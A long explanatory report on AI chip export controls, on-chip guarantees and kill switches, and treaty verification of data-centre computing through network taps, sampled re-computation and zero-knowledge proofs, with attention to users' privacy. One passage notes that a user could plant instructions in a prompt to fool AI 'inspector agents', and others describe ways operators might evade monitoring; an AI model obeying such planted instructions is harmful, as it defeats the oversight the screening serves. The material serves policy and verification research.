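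A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 15 January 2026 relaxed controls on selling China chips up to about the power of Nvidia's H200. The department began to consider licences case by case instead of presuming refusal, but it attached conditions. The exporter must certify that the Chinese buyer identifies its own customers strictly enough to prevent unauthorised remote access, and the buyer must show adequate security. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they leave the country. Sales of any model to China may not exceed half the volume sold to American customers.

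Banks have followed customer rules like these for decades, and the effects on privacy could be similar. The American government receives a description of the buyer's procedures, but the customer records stay with a company in China, within reach of the Chinese police. An American rule against military use thus gives Chinese cloud companies another reason to keep files on their users. The effect is probably small, because Chinese law already makes internet companies verify their users' identities. In a country without such a law, the rule could lead companies to start keeping these files.

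A second rule, reported on 16 November in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026), covers Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. An overseas data centre now needs an American licence to supply more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies headquartered in China, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). An H200 scores about 15,800 points, so the limit is about 760 of them. An individual who rents a few chips is exempt, but a data centre has to find out who its customers are and who owns them to know whether it has reached the limit.

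The rules also require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, which the department considers risky. Rudometkin thought extra safeguards were a good way to remove dishonest buyers but worried about "vilifying an entire region", since customers who had already passed background checks now faced another round.

Nvidia reportedly goes further than the rules require. According to The Information, it makes neoclouds hand over lists of their customers, and how much capacity each customer needs, before it allocates any chips. Nvidia declined to comment. The reason may be scarcity as well as export controls, because the lists would help Nvidia decide which orders were real. The lists would also give a private company information about who is buying computing power around the world, and a government could demand it.

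### China's complaint about the H20

China objected to chip tracking before any American law required it. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" (hidden means of access) in the H20. Nvidia had weakened this chip to satisfy American export limits, and two weeks earlier it had said that Washington would let it resume sales to China. The regulator cited American legislators' calls for tracking features and claimed that American AI experts had said Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It asked Nvidia for an explanation and documents, but published no technical evidence.

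Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors for remote control. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the chips had no kill switches either and should not have them. He compared the idea to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device designed to let American law enforcement read messages. The CAIS Action Fund rejects the comparison because a location check does not decrypt anything. That answers the concern about private messages but not the one about remote shutdown, which Reber also raised.

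Later that August, Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of advanced chips they thought were likely to end up in China, as Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) recounts. The trackers were in the shipments, not in the chips' circuits, so they did not contradict Nvidia. But they showed that the American government was willing to attach hidden instruments to commercial goods, as it reportedly did with the camera relays in Iraq.

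Neither side could have settled the matter with evidence. Nvidia can deny that a backdoor exists, but it cannot easily prove that none exists, because nobody can examine every circuit in a modern chip. The designers of warhead detectors faced the same problem. The American laboratory tests in the January 2026 rule may not reassure Beijing, which would see them as putting each chip in a rival's hands shortly before delivery.

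The Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20, and in August 2025 Nvidia reportedly told suppliers to stop work on it. In January 2026 Reuters reported that China had allowed three of its largest technology companies to buy the more powerful H200. According to Faisal, by December Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under licence and had told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it had earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips there in the previous quarter. When the Senate prepared to add the Chip Security Act and two other export bills to its defence bill in July, Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

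Security was probably not China's only motive, since it also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, find no sign that access to the H200 has changed that policy. But the proposals in Congress gave the regulator a plausible security argument, and would give the same one to any government that wanted to refuse American monitoring equipment under a treaty.

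### Chips that enforce rules

A location check leaves enforcement to people. In three reports in 2025, James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple proposed "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or flexHEGs, which would allow the hardware itself to do the enforcing. No AI chip on sale has them. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, published a shorter proposal by one of the four.

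The design adds a second processor, the guarantee processor, to the AI chip and seals both in an enclosure that detects tampering. An interlock connects the guarantee processor to the path data takes in and out of the AI chip, so it can check the chip's work and block it if the rules require it. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the system erases its secret keys and disables the chip.

Suppose a treaty bans training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations without a licence. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,000 years to reach that limit, so no chip could enforce it by counting only its own operations. The guarantee processors in a data centre would have to share signed tallies and stop the training when the model's total reached the limit. An outside inspector would need to learn only that the rule had been followed, not what the model was or what data it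 was trained on.

Other rules could require a chip to prove that a model had passed a safety test, or change what the chip may do depending on its location. IFP's proposal also suggests proving that nobody had trained a model on data useful for making biological weapons, though it treats this as more ambitious. It asks for about $30 million over three years to build and test a prototype, which the industry would then develop into a product.

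The reports describe two kinds of agreement. In one, the chips only supply evidence, and governments decide how to respond to a breach. In the other, the chips automatically enforce agreed rules, and signed updates change those rules. The first leaves more room for disputes and for cheating between checks, while the second gives great power to whoever can sign an update.

The guarantees protect privacy well because the checking happens inside the chip and sensitive data need not leave it. But a chip that keeps every prompt secret can still block them. The same machinery that stops an unlicensed training run could, with a new rule, stop a model from answering questions about a massacre or an opposition leader. IFP wants secure updates partly to fix security flaws and partly for "possible rule-set changes". The proposal would make the design public so that independent experts could look for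 hidden functions. That would help people notice a bad rule, but they couldn't reject it if their chips stopped working without the update.

The most important safeguard for users is who controls the signing key. If one government holds it, the chips enforce that government's policy. If several rival governments must sign together, none can easily add a rule for its own purposes. They might still agree on a rule that suits them all, and most governments would like to suppress some speech.

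### One signature for every chip

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a simpler switch in a January 2025 essay, to let humanity cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two if AI became dangerous. He would first try making companies legally liable for harm from AI, and he offered the switch in case that proved too weak.

In his scheme, industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that let it run only if it received three signatures each week from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. In effect, each body would sign only the number of the week, so every chip would accept the same signatures. Anyone who had them could copy them to another machine, so the bodies could not keep one data centre running while stopping the rest.

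The signers could try to cheat by signing in secret and giving the signatures only to their friends. To prevent this, Buterin suggested that the chips could also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures were on a blockchain, a public ledger copied across many computers. Nobody could then run a chip on signatures that were not public.

Licences for individual devices use almost the same technology, but they let the issuer choose whose chips to stop. The issuer signs a message containing one chip's number and an expiry date, and the chip stops working if no new licence arrives.

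| Design | What the controller signs | Who has to stop | What the controller must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for each device | One chip's number and an expiry date | The owner of that chip | Which chips exist, and who owns them if it wants to target someone |
| FlexHEG rules | A set of permitted and forbidden uses | Anyone whose work breaks a rule | Nothing about individual users |
| Buterin's signatures | The current week | Everyone | Nothing |

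A registry like the one Huizenga's text would allow could link chip numbers to their owners' names. A government with that registry and the power to issue licences could shut down the servers of a newspaper or political party that owned its chips. Most people and organisations rent their computing power. Cutting off the chip one tenant is using achieves little, because the cloud company can move the work to another chip. The government could instead threaten the cloud company with the loss of all its licences unless it dropped the customer. Banks also drop customers when they fear a regulator, and the customer may never learn why the account was closed.

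Buterin's switch is useless for such purposes, since silencing one critic would mean shutting down every bank, hospital and ministry that depended on the same kind of hardware. It also allows less surveillance than a location check. The signatures can travel one way, from a public website to the chip, so the chip doesn't have to reveal where it is, who owns it or even that it exists.

Because all three bodies must sign each week, any one of them can stop every chip, whether through malice, a political quarrel or a computer failure. If each body independently had a 1% chance of failing to sign in any given week, the chance of at least one accidental shutdown in a year would be 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁶, or about 79%. If any two signatures were enough, that chance would fall to about 1.5%, but two bodies could then keep the chips running over the objections of the third. The bodies could also sign several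 weeks in advance, which would give them time to fix a fault but would delay an emergency stop by the same number of weeks.

A switch that applies to everyone equally also cannot be used to punish a single smuggler or treaty violator, so it would not replace export controls. Buterin regards export controls as trusting one's own side and distrusting the other, and thinks it better to limit everyone equally. He also expected the scheme to resist abuse, because having to go online each week would annoy people enough to discourage governments from extending it to home computers. He expected that building the switch into the hardware would make it harder to exempt favoured users such as armies, whom a legal order to shut down might well exempt.

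That second protection lasts only while all the chips are alike. A manufacturer could make some without the switch for its own government, or a firmware update could enable existing chips to recognise individual licences. Buterin suggested random inspections to catch such exceptions. Inspectors would need access to military data centres, where states are least willing to admit them.

### The objection to control after sale

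Vipra, in *The threat of on-chip AI hardware controls*, a 2024 essay in an Oxford journal of international affairs, objects to the whole approach, arguing that such controls let a third party monitor lawful computing, change what people may do with hardware they have bought, and shut it down. A government could use them against any activity it found inconvenient, including the ordinary business of a company that competed with firms it favoured. She expects the controls to spread beyond their original purpose, as can happen when police adopt facial recognition to find missing children and soon use it for mass surveillance. She also argues that temporary licences would make a chip's owner more like a tenant.

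Defenders of the guarantees reply that without technical checks, governments must either ignore misuse or resort to intrusive oversight. In IFP's proposal, the chips would do the checking, so nobody would have to read a company's data. This answers the part of the objection about monitoring better than the part about control, because a company prevented from running a lawful program is harmed even if nobody sees the program.

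The objection applies more strongly to some designs than to others. A timed location check on data-centre chips neither reads nor changes lawful work, so the danger is mainly in what someone might add to it later. Buterin's switch interferes with lawful use only when it stops everyone. Device licences and updatable rules fit Vipra's description closely, because they control what particular owners or programs may do. A law that limited a location check's functions, required public notice of firmware changes and forbade off-switches for individual devices would address much of her complaint, but the June text does not go that far.

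Vipra also doubts that such controls would create trust between states. If the United States can impose them on every chip it exports, other countries cannot verify that it isn't making unmonitored chips for itself or keeping secret access to the monitored ones. She predicted that countries would respond by building their own chips, and that the new powers over people and companies would remain after the controls had lost their original purpose. China's reaction to the H20 fits that prediction, although China was pursuing its own chips long before the dispute. Her argument is weaker against a design that several countries develop together and inspect in each other's territory. Such a project would resemble the joint work on warhead detectors that the United States and Russia planned in the 1990s.

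## Monitoring what AI data centres compute

A location check can show that a chip is in Singapore, but not whether it is answering customers' questions or training a model that a treaty forbids. To find out, a verifier needs evidence about the computations. Early proposals dealt only with how companies train models, but later ones also cover how people use the finished models, including the questions they type.

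### From training runs to users' requests

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that governments verify rules on training large AI models by monitoring the chips that do it. Baker and colleagues explain the central check, which resembles an earlier technique called proof-of-learning. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training, along with the code and data used in between. An inspector picks a stretch of training at random, repeats it on trusted chips and compares the result with the next saved copy. If the developer lied about how it trained the model, the result and the saved copy should differ. A developer might still fake a record of training that never happened, so inspectors would need further tests.

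Shavit's proposal dealt only with training, so the records inspectors would check belonged to the developer. Training data often contains personal information, but people who only ask the finished model questions do not usually appear in it.

That limit is hard to keep because the same chips can train a model and serve it to customers, so a verifier looking for secret training has to account for both. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues described how to re-run samples from deployed models as well. They noted that the operator might then have to store users' prompts, which could include medical records or classified intelligence, and that merely storing them creates a risk of leaks.

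### Six approaches

A verifier has to confirm that an operator described its work accurately, that the work followed the rules, that the declared data centres did nothing else, and that no hidden ones exist. Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent ways to do all this.

| Approach | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into AI chips | The chips sign records of the code and data they process | Hackers may defeat the features, and fixing them may mean replacing the chips |
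| Network taps | Separate devices copy data passing between chips, and trusted computers compare it with the declared work | The most thorough versions need redesigned networking hardware |
| Power meters and other physical sensors | Trusted computers re-run samples of declared work, and the sensors show whether the chips did much more | A smaller violation could hide within the margin of error |
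| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations to the verifier in confidence | A state could involve only a few loyal people |
| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Governments spy on each other's AI projects | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Features built into chips would show the most about what a data centre computes, but researchers keep finding vulnerabilities in them. Intel counted 55 that were discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions. Replacing four million H100s, an older Nvidia chip, at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

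Methods that rely on employees need no new technology and reveal little about users, but they put the employees at risk. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring a state to send many employees to an office guarded by the verifier, for visits of equal length, so that an informer's visit looks like everyone else's. They also considered better lie detectors, but did not recommend developing them because governments could abuse the technology.

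Harack and colleagues concluded the same month that nobody could yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but that a few years of serious work could change this. New features inside AI chips would take several years to design and spread, while separate devices on the network might take only several months of concentrated effort. In their plan, either the chips or the network devices produce hash commitments, and the operator later sends the matching data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard together. Software there checks the data against the rules without letting either side read it.

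The monitoring tools are still unfinished. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, the blogger David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, surveyed the field and concluded that a treaty signed today to pause training would probably mean shutting data centres down, with inspectors and satellites to confirm it. Finished monitoring tools would let the data centres reopen. A closed data centre has no users to monitor, so the privacy problem arises only because countries would want to keep using AI under a treaty.

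### One request, step by step

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* contains the most detailed plan for network taps. Cankaya wrote this working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, and published it partly so that experts would point out its mistakes. His earlier note, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, explains that engineers can add taps to any existing AI data centre and that inspectors can check the captured traffic later.

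Cankaya imagines an agreement between rivals such as the United States and China. It might allow only approved models to run and forbid using them for fraud, covert influence campaigns, or helping unapproved users with chemical or biological weapons, for example. The hardest violation to catch would be an operator secretly using an approved model for a forbidden purpose, because only the text would reveal it. He therefore wants evidence that identifies every computation, and he asks readers whether that is too ambitious.

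Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether her employer may dismiss her for joining a strike.

1. Her question travels over an optical fibre into a pod, a group of perhaps a few hundred AI chips, and the answer returns the same way. A splitter on the fibre sends a copy of the light to a tap.
2. The tap receives one continuous stream, in which her question travels among other customers' requests, file transfers and engineers' commands. It hashes the stream in chunks without working out what they contain.
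3. The hashes leave the tap on another fibre. This also splits, so the operator and the verifier both receive and store them.
4. The operator hashes its own copy of the traffic and confirms that the tap sent the correct hashes and nothing else.
5. The operator keeps the readable traffic. It also writes a manifest, which lists what the hashes represent, such as the answer to a particular request.
6. Weeks later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and hers is among them. The operator passes the matching text to an isolated set of machines inside the data centre, with the details needed to repeat the computation.
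7. The machines hash the text to confirm that it matches what the tap recorded. They run the declared model on her question and check that it gives the same answer. Then they screen the result for forbidden models, secret training and forbidden uses.
8. If the machines agree, they release the result to both sides. For a clean sample, it may consist only of the hashes that the verifier asked about.

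The verifier never receives the user's question. If the operator cannot produce text that matches the hash, it fails the check outright. If the re-run gives a different answer, the operator may have lied about which model it used, or there may have been a technical fault. If the machines' results differ from one another, they release nothing and an investigation begins.

Repeating a computation exactly is hard because computers round numbers, and the order of addition affects the rounding. With three significant figures, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. An AI chip adds millions of numbers in an order that depends partly on how many requests it is handling together, and a tiny rounding difference can change a word in the answer. Cankaya proposes that the operator record the number of requests handled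 together, the type of chip, the software versions and how the chips divided the work. He has demonstrated exact repetition on a small model, Qwen3 4B.

### How each side checks the other's devices

Neither government would trust a complex chip made by the other. Researchers have sabotaged chips by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, which leaves the visible layout intact. The designers of warhead detectors never managed to build complex electronics that both sides trusted. Cankaya instead proposes that each side use its own devices and watch what the other's devices send. Both sides then need to trust only simple optical parts, fibres and enclosures. The simplest splitter is made of glass fibres fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

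The verifier's tap sits in the operator's building and handles customers' text, so the operator must be sure that it sends out only hashes. Recomputing the hashes catches a false one, but a tap designed to leak data could also hide a message in the timing or wavelength of its light. The operator's equipment therefore converts the signal to electricity and retransmits it as new light, at times the operator can vary. Because the operator could alter the hashes at this step, another splitter returns the forwarded signal to the verifier's device, which compares it with the original. The tap sends no timestamps, since their last digits could carry a hidden message, and both sides record when the hashes arrive.

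The audit machines are a greater risk because they handle readable text and run complicated software. Cankaya proposes at least three, built from different parts, with one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They all receive the same inputs over one-way links, and nothing leaves until their outputs match.

Re-running a model takes fast AI chips, and perhaps neither side can secure them against tampering. A small, simple computer therefore controls the chips. It sends them the original input but not the output that the operator recorded, so a rigged chip cannot copy that output. The small computer then compares the two outputs itself.

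The verifier could still make its own machine disagree on purpose, and the disagreement itself would carry one bit of information out of the building. The parties would have to agree on how many such faults to tolerate. Mismatches can also happen by accident, as when a cosmic ray flips a bit in a computer's memory. The agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every mismatch as cheating, but a cheat could escape notice if it excused them all. Cankaya cites the mistaken confidence about Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating over ambiguous technical signs, but he leaves the investigation procedure for others to settle.

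An operator could bypass the taps with a secret connection. Cankaya therefore wants continuous monitoring of the cables, the building's perimeter, everyone who enters, and any suspicious radio or sound signals. The taps also can't detect a data centre that a state has not declared.

### How many requests the verifier has to check

If a share *p* of requests breaks the rules and the verifier checks *n* of them at random, its chance of finding at least one violation is:

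1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 0.1% of requests break the rules and the verifier samples 3,000, its chance of missing every violation is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. If it finds no violations, it can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of requests break the rules. The size of the data centre makes no difference. In Cankaya's example, 200,000 chips answer about 17 billion requests a day, so a sample of 3,000 is about one request in 5.7 million.

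| Requests checked | Violating share ruled out above | Requests a day that this share represents | Fraction checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.99% | 168 million | 1 in 57 million |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 51 million | 1 in 17 million |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 17 million | 1 in 5.7 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 5.1 million | 1 in 1.7 million |

The formula assumes that the machines detect every violation they examine. If they missed half, the verifier would need about 6,000 samples to reach the same result.

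Repeating the audit makes it much more likely to catch lasting violations. A state that broke the rules in 0.01% of requests would escape one day's 3,000 checks about three times in four, but it would escape 30 daily audits in a row only about once in 8,000 attempts. Cankaya argues that a state trying to stay hidden will not cheat if the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. That makes modest sampling enough to deter a secret programme that has to run for months.

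Sampling 3,000 requests a day would also expose few people. Someone who sends 20 requests a day would have about a 1 in 800 chance of having any of them sampled in a year. But Cankaya expects automated software to screen millions of computations a day, and if two million requests were sampled daily, the same person could expect to have about one sampled each year. Some audits would also take in bystanders' text, because when the manifest does not say which hashes make up a request, the verifier has to ask for a stretch of traffic long enough to contain whole files.

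But sampling is almost useless for policing individuals. If a treaty aimed to stop any single user from getting help with a nerve agent, 3,000 samples would have a 1 in 5.7 million chance of including that user's request. Governments would have to screen every request to enforce such a rule.

### Pilots

Perrigo's *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (2026) describes a small group of engineers trying to turn these ideas into equipment. In July 2026 leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* by Amodo, a hardware engineering firm. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-computation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot uses DiFR, a method that checks statistically whether the declared model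 could have produced an answer, so the recomputed numbers need not match the originals exactly. Cankaya and colleagues expected a demonstration version of their tap to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months.

The start-up Lucid Computing is preparing a tougher test, which it describes in *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*. It will install its equipment on two servers, each with eight H100 chips, in a government-funded research institute that runs real work on them. The system will try to verify where the computing happens, what jobs run and which model is loaded. The institute will plan its own attacks on the system without showing Lucid the plan in advance, and will publish the results even if they are bad. The attacks will include faking power readings, forging the chips' signed reports and tampering with the hardware.

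The project will last 18 months. Lucid aims to use power consumption to estimate the amount of computing done to within 10% of benchmark figures. It also aims to detect any unauthorised move of the chips and fix every serious security flaw found. Neither company's announcement reports any results. Lucid concedes that nobody has worked out how to scale from two servers to 100,000 chips. It cites a progress review by Amodo that rates the security of re-computation servers as "not on track" and finds that attack tests on re-computation have not started.

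Lucid's equipment handles less of users' text than Cankaya's design does. It records measurements of the network traffic but never copies or keeps the full traffic. It relies partly on secure enclaves, which are security features built into chips, to show which model is running. Cankaya considers relying on such features too risky between rival states.

### Who can read the archive

Cankaya lists the privacy of AI users among his design's most important properties, and the design seems to protect it well against a foreign verifier, because confidential data never leaves the monitored data centre, even in encrypted form. But the readable archive stays in the host state. As a precaution, Cankaya assumes that the host government may be working secretly with all its domestic companies, in which case it can read whatever the operator keeps. He makes this assumption to stop the government from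 cheating on the treaty, but the design does not protect users from the same collusion.

The woman's question about the strike would therefore stay in the archive. The operator could regenerate the answer from the question, the model and the recorded settings, but not the question itself. The company's ordinary account records would probably link the request to her name.

Companies already store many conversations, and police can often demand them, but some AI companies now offer zero data retention, which an operator under this scheme could not. If a company deleted a question at a customer's request and the verifier picked the matching hash, the company would fail the check just as if it had destroyed evidence of a violation. The hashes would also make the archive more useful to a prosecutor, because they would show that nobody had altered the text since the tap recorded it. Cost would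 not limit the archive much, since Baker and colleagues estimate that storing usage data for a month adds about 0.01% to the cost of processing it.

It would be hard to spy on users with these taps. Similar devices already help police to intercept communications, and Cankaya cites one product in use at roughly 100 American service providers as evidence that the technology is mature. But the taps he proposes would contain fixed circuits that produce only hashes, and the operator would check everything they sent. Adding a list of banned words would mean replacing the hardware.

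The inspection software, by contrast, is meant to change. Cankaya wants inspectors to be able to write new checks without new hardware and run them on old records, so that a cheat cannot predict what later software will find. The same ability would let a government search users' questions from last year for something it banned this year. "Inspector agents", AI systems that read the material and return a verdict, might do part of the screening. A user could plant instructions in a prompt to fool such an agent, and the agent might also misjudge innocent text.

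The parties could require both governments to sign any new inspection program before the audit machines run it. That would stop either one from secretly adding a search for dissidents to the official audit. But the host government could still order the company to run a separate program on the archive, and nothing in the design would alert the verifier. The agreed rules might also be misused. A ban on "covert influence campaigns" could be stretched to cover an opposition group, much as some governments have stretched their definitions of terrorism under FATF's rules.

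In their paper on the tap, Cankaya and colleagues do not address which computations a treaty should allow. Engineers can reasonably leave that question to others, but the answer determines how much a government can ask about the people whose data is in the archive.

### Keeping less text

Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the risk of storing users' data. Operators could encrypt it and keep it in the user's own country. This would help protect the data from hackers and foreign governments, but not from the user's own government, which could order the company to decrypt it. Large customers could keep their own logs and submit them when asked. Police who wanted patients' questions would then have to approach each hospital separately instead of going to one AI company.

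To protect privacy, small users could vouch that their use complied with the rules, instead of having the operator store their text. But a cheater could pose as thousands of small users, so the verifier would have to check the identities of a sample of them, which would create a new record of who uses AI.

A better option would be to delete most of the text quickly. The verifier could pick hashes at random soon after receiving them, and the operator could keep the matching text and erase the rest. If the verifier chose an hour later, the operator in Cankaya's example would need to hold about 700 million requests at any time, plus the few thousand selected each day. But the operator must not learn the choice while it is still handling the requests, or it could change its behaviour in response. The verifier would also be unable to recheck the erased requests later with better software. Even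 if a treaty allowed deletion, a host government could still order the company to keep everything.

### Checks that need no text

Some rules need much less evidence. Verifying a limit on how many AI chips a country may own requires only counting the chips and searching for hidden ones. Baker and colleagues point out that the verifier doesn't need to know how anyone uses them.

Other checks are meant to distinguish training from answering requests. Training a large model usually needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, while a small group can answer requests. Engineers could lock chips into small groups that are impractical for large-scale training. Inspectors could also fill a machine's memory with random data and demand pieces of it at short notice. If the machine had kept a secret program in memory, the random data would not all fit. Filling the memory of a whole pod takes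 tens of minutes, and the test cannot show what happened between tests, but it reveals no user's text.

Electrical measurements can run continuously. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tested whether the current flowing into a chip can show that the chip is doing the work its operator declared. The researchers used an Nvidia H200 and sensors supplied by Amodo, and hid periods of training within declared work for customers. A trial on one chip cannot show how the check would perform across a data centre whose owner is trying to defeat it.

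| Check | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | How much computing power a state has declared | What anyone uses it for |
| Locking chips into small groups | That large-scale training on them is impractical | Whether users break rules with a permitted model |
| Filling the memory | That a machine held no hidden program during the test | What ran before and after |
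| Measuring supply current | Whether the chip seems to be training | What the model was asked |
| Re-running samples of requests | Which model ran and what people used it for | What happens in undeclared data centres |

Only the last of these checks needs users' text. The others are less precise as well as less detailed. If estimates of computing from power use were consistently 10% too low, the largest error Lucid's target allows, 20,000 chips' worth of work could go unnoticed in a fleet of 200,000, which could be enough to hide a project that a treaty was meant to stop. If a sample of 3,000 requests contained no violations, only about 200 chips' worth could remain hidden, assuming all requests took the same amount of computing.

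Cankaya argues that knowing a state's total computing, or how it is split between training and use, is not enough to tell whether the state is following the rules. This is true of the rules he has in mind, which restrict what people do with models, but much less so of a pause on large training runs. Even for a pause, though, training has become harder to distinguish from use. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a program grades them, and the developer trains the model on the results. Much of that work looks like serving customers, so a check that looks only for ordinary training could miss it.

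A treaty could use electrical measurements routinely and require the operator to keep text only after a suspicious measurement. Most users' questions would then never enter a treaty archive. But the verifier could not examine text from before that measurement, so a state could finish a short violation before the operator started keeping evidence. Baker and colleagues propose a similar escalation, from requests for clarification to more intrusive checks.

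## Zero-knowledge proofs and secure hardware for claims about AI

An audit that re-runs a sample of users' requests has to feed their text into machines that inspectors helped to choose. A zero-knowledge proof could make those machines unnecessary, because the operator could prove, without sharing the text with anyone, that the declared model gave an answer. Such proofs were long too slow to be practical for language models. In 2024, a leading system needed about 13 minutes to prove one pass through a mid-sized model. In November 2026, two teams published systems that need less than two minutes of computing per request for larger models.

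### From an answer to a statement

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the claim to be proved as:

y = F(W, x, r)

Here y is the answer, x is the prompt, and W is the model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training. The random seed r determines which word the model picks when several are plausible, and F is the exact procedure for the computation. The operator first publishes a hash commitment to the weights, then proves that it knows weights that match the commitment and satisfy the equation.

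Most steps of F multiply large matrices (grids of numbers), and a verifier can check such a product without redoing the multiplication. Suppose the prover claims that multiplying the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8) gives the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The verifier picks two random numbers, say 3 and 5, and uses them to combine the columns of the claimed answer, which gives 19×3 + 22×5 = 167 and 43×3 + 50×5 = 379. Combining the columns of the second matrix in the same way gives 45 and 61. Multiplying the first matrix by those two numbers gives 1×45 + 2×61 = 167 and 3×45 + 4×61 = 379, so the claim passes. If the prover had written 51 instead of 50, the claimed answer would have given 384 instead of 379, and the check would have failed.

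Multiplying two matrices, each with 4,096 rows and columns, takes about 69 billion multiplications, and checking the result takes about 50 million. Real systems use a related but more elaborate test, in which the prover does most of the arithmetic and commitments hide the numbers.

Models also use curved functions such as exponentials, which are awkward to prove with addition and multiplication. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024), in *zkLLM*, handle them with tables of permitted values. The prover shows that every value it used is in the table by counting how often it used each row. If the table holds the numbers 1 to 4 and the prover used 2, 3 and 3, then for any number X:

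1/(X+2) + 1/(X+3) + 1/(X+3) = 1 × 1/(X+2) + 2 × 1/(X+3)

The verifier tests the equation at a random X. A forbidden value such as 7 would add 1/(X+7) to the left side, which no count of permitted rows could balance except by an unlikely coincidence. The proof works backwards in this way from the answer through the model's layers, until the only claims left concern the prompt and the committed weights.

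The game with the coloured balls convinced only the person who made the random choices. Many modern systems instead derive the "random" numbers by hashing everything the prover has already written, which leaves the prover no practical way to steer them. Anyone can then check the proof, even years later, so an inspector could pass it to another government.

Proof systems work with whole numbers, while AI chips round decimals, so engineers usually convert the model to whole numbers first, which changes it slightly. Solberg's converted version of the model Qwen2.5-32B has the same most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) as the original 86.3% of the time. The operator therefore has to serve the converted model to customers as well, or the proof will cover a different model from the one they used.

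### What stays visible

Sun and colleagues' system keeps the weights secret, but the verifier writes the prompt, reads the answer and knows the model's structure. This suits their intended use, in which police write prompts to test a company's model, but not an audit of customers' requests. *NanoZK* (2026) also keeps the prompt private. The public data are the commitment to the weights, the answer, and hashes of the data passed between consecutive layers of the model.

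A model's answer often reveals the user's question. For example, anyone who reads an explanation of whether an employer may dismiss a worker for joining a strike can largely infer the prompt. An audit would therefore have to keep both the prompt and the answer private, and reveal only that the declared model produced the answer.

Most systems also expose the model's architecture, such as how many layers it has and how wide they are, because the verifier needs to know what computation to check. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system that conceals the weights, the provider's hidden instructions and the model's private reasoning, but its proofs still reveal the model's rough dimensions. These would interest a competitor but contain no information about users.

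Some proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each of Solberg's proofs reveals a small amount of the internal calculation, and Solberg estimates that a secret model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. An audit of 3,000 requests a day would reach that number within a week, so the system as built is meant for models whose weights are already public.

### What a proof costs

ZKML, one of the first zero-knowledge proof systems for language models, took about an hour to prove an answer from a GPT-2 model with 81 million weights, according to Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. In February 2026, Pal, Zahran and colleagues, in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, still described zero-knowledge proofs as thousands of times slower than running the model.

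Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve and mentions checks on compliance with limits on the pace of AI development as one possible use. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve takes 70 to 95 times as much computing as running the model. Solberg's system, Sable, followed the same month and takes 41 to 50 times as much. The table compares both with Sun and colleagues' zkLLM. Each system ran on a different GPU (the type of chip that runs AI models), so the times are only roughly comparable.

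| System | Model | Text per proof | Time on one GPU | Weights hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds | Yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion weights, of which each token uses 16.15 billion | 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds each, in batches of 24 | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | No |

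The two newer systems prove different things. By default, FlashProve checks only the most likely next token after a stretch of text. It can check every token of a stored reply, but to a looser standard, and a reply that the provider cut short still passes as complete. Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the point at which the model stopped.

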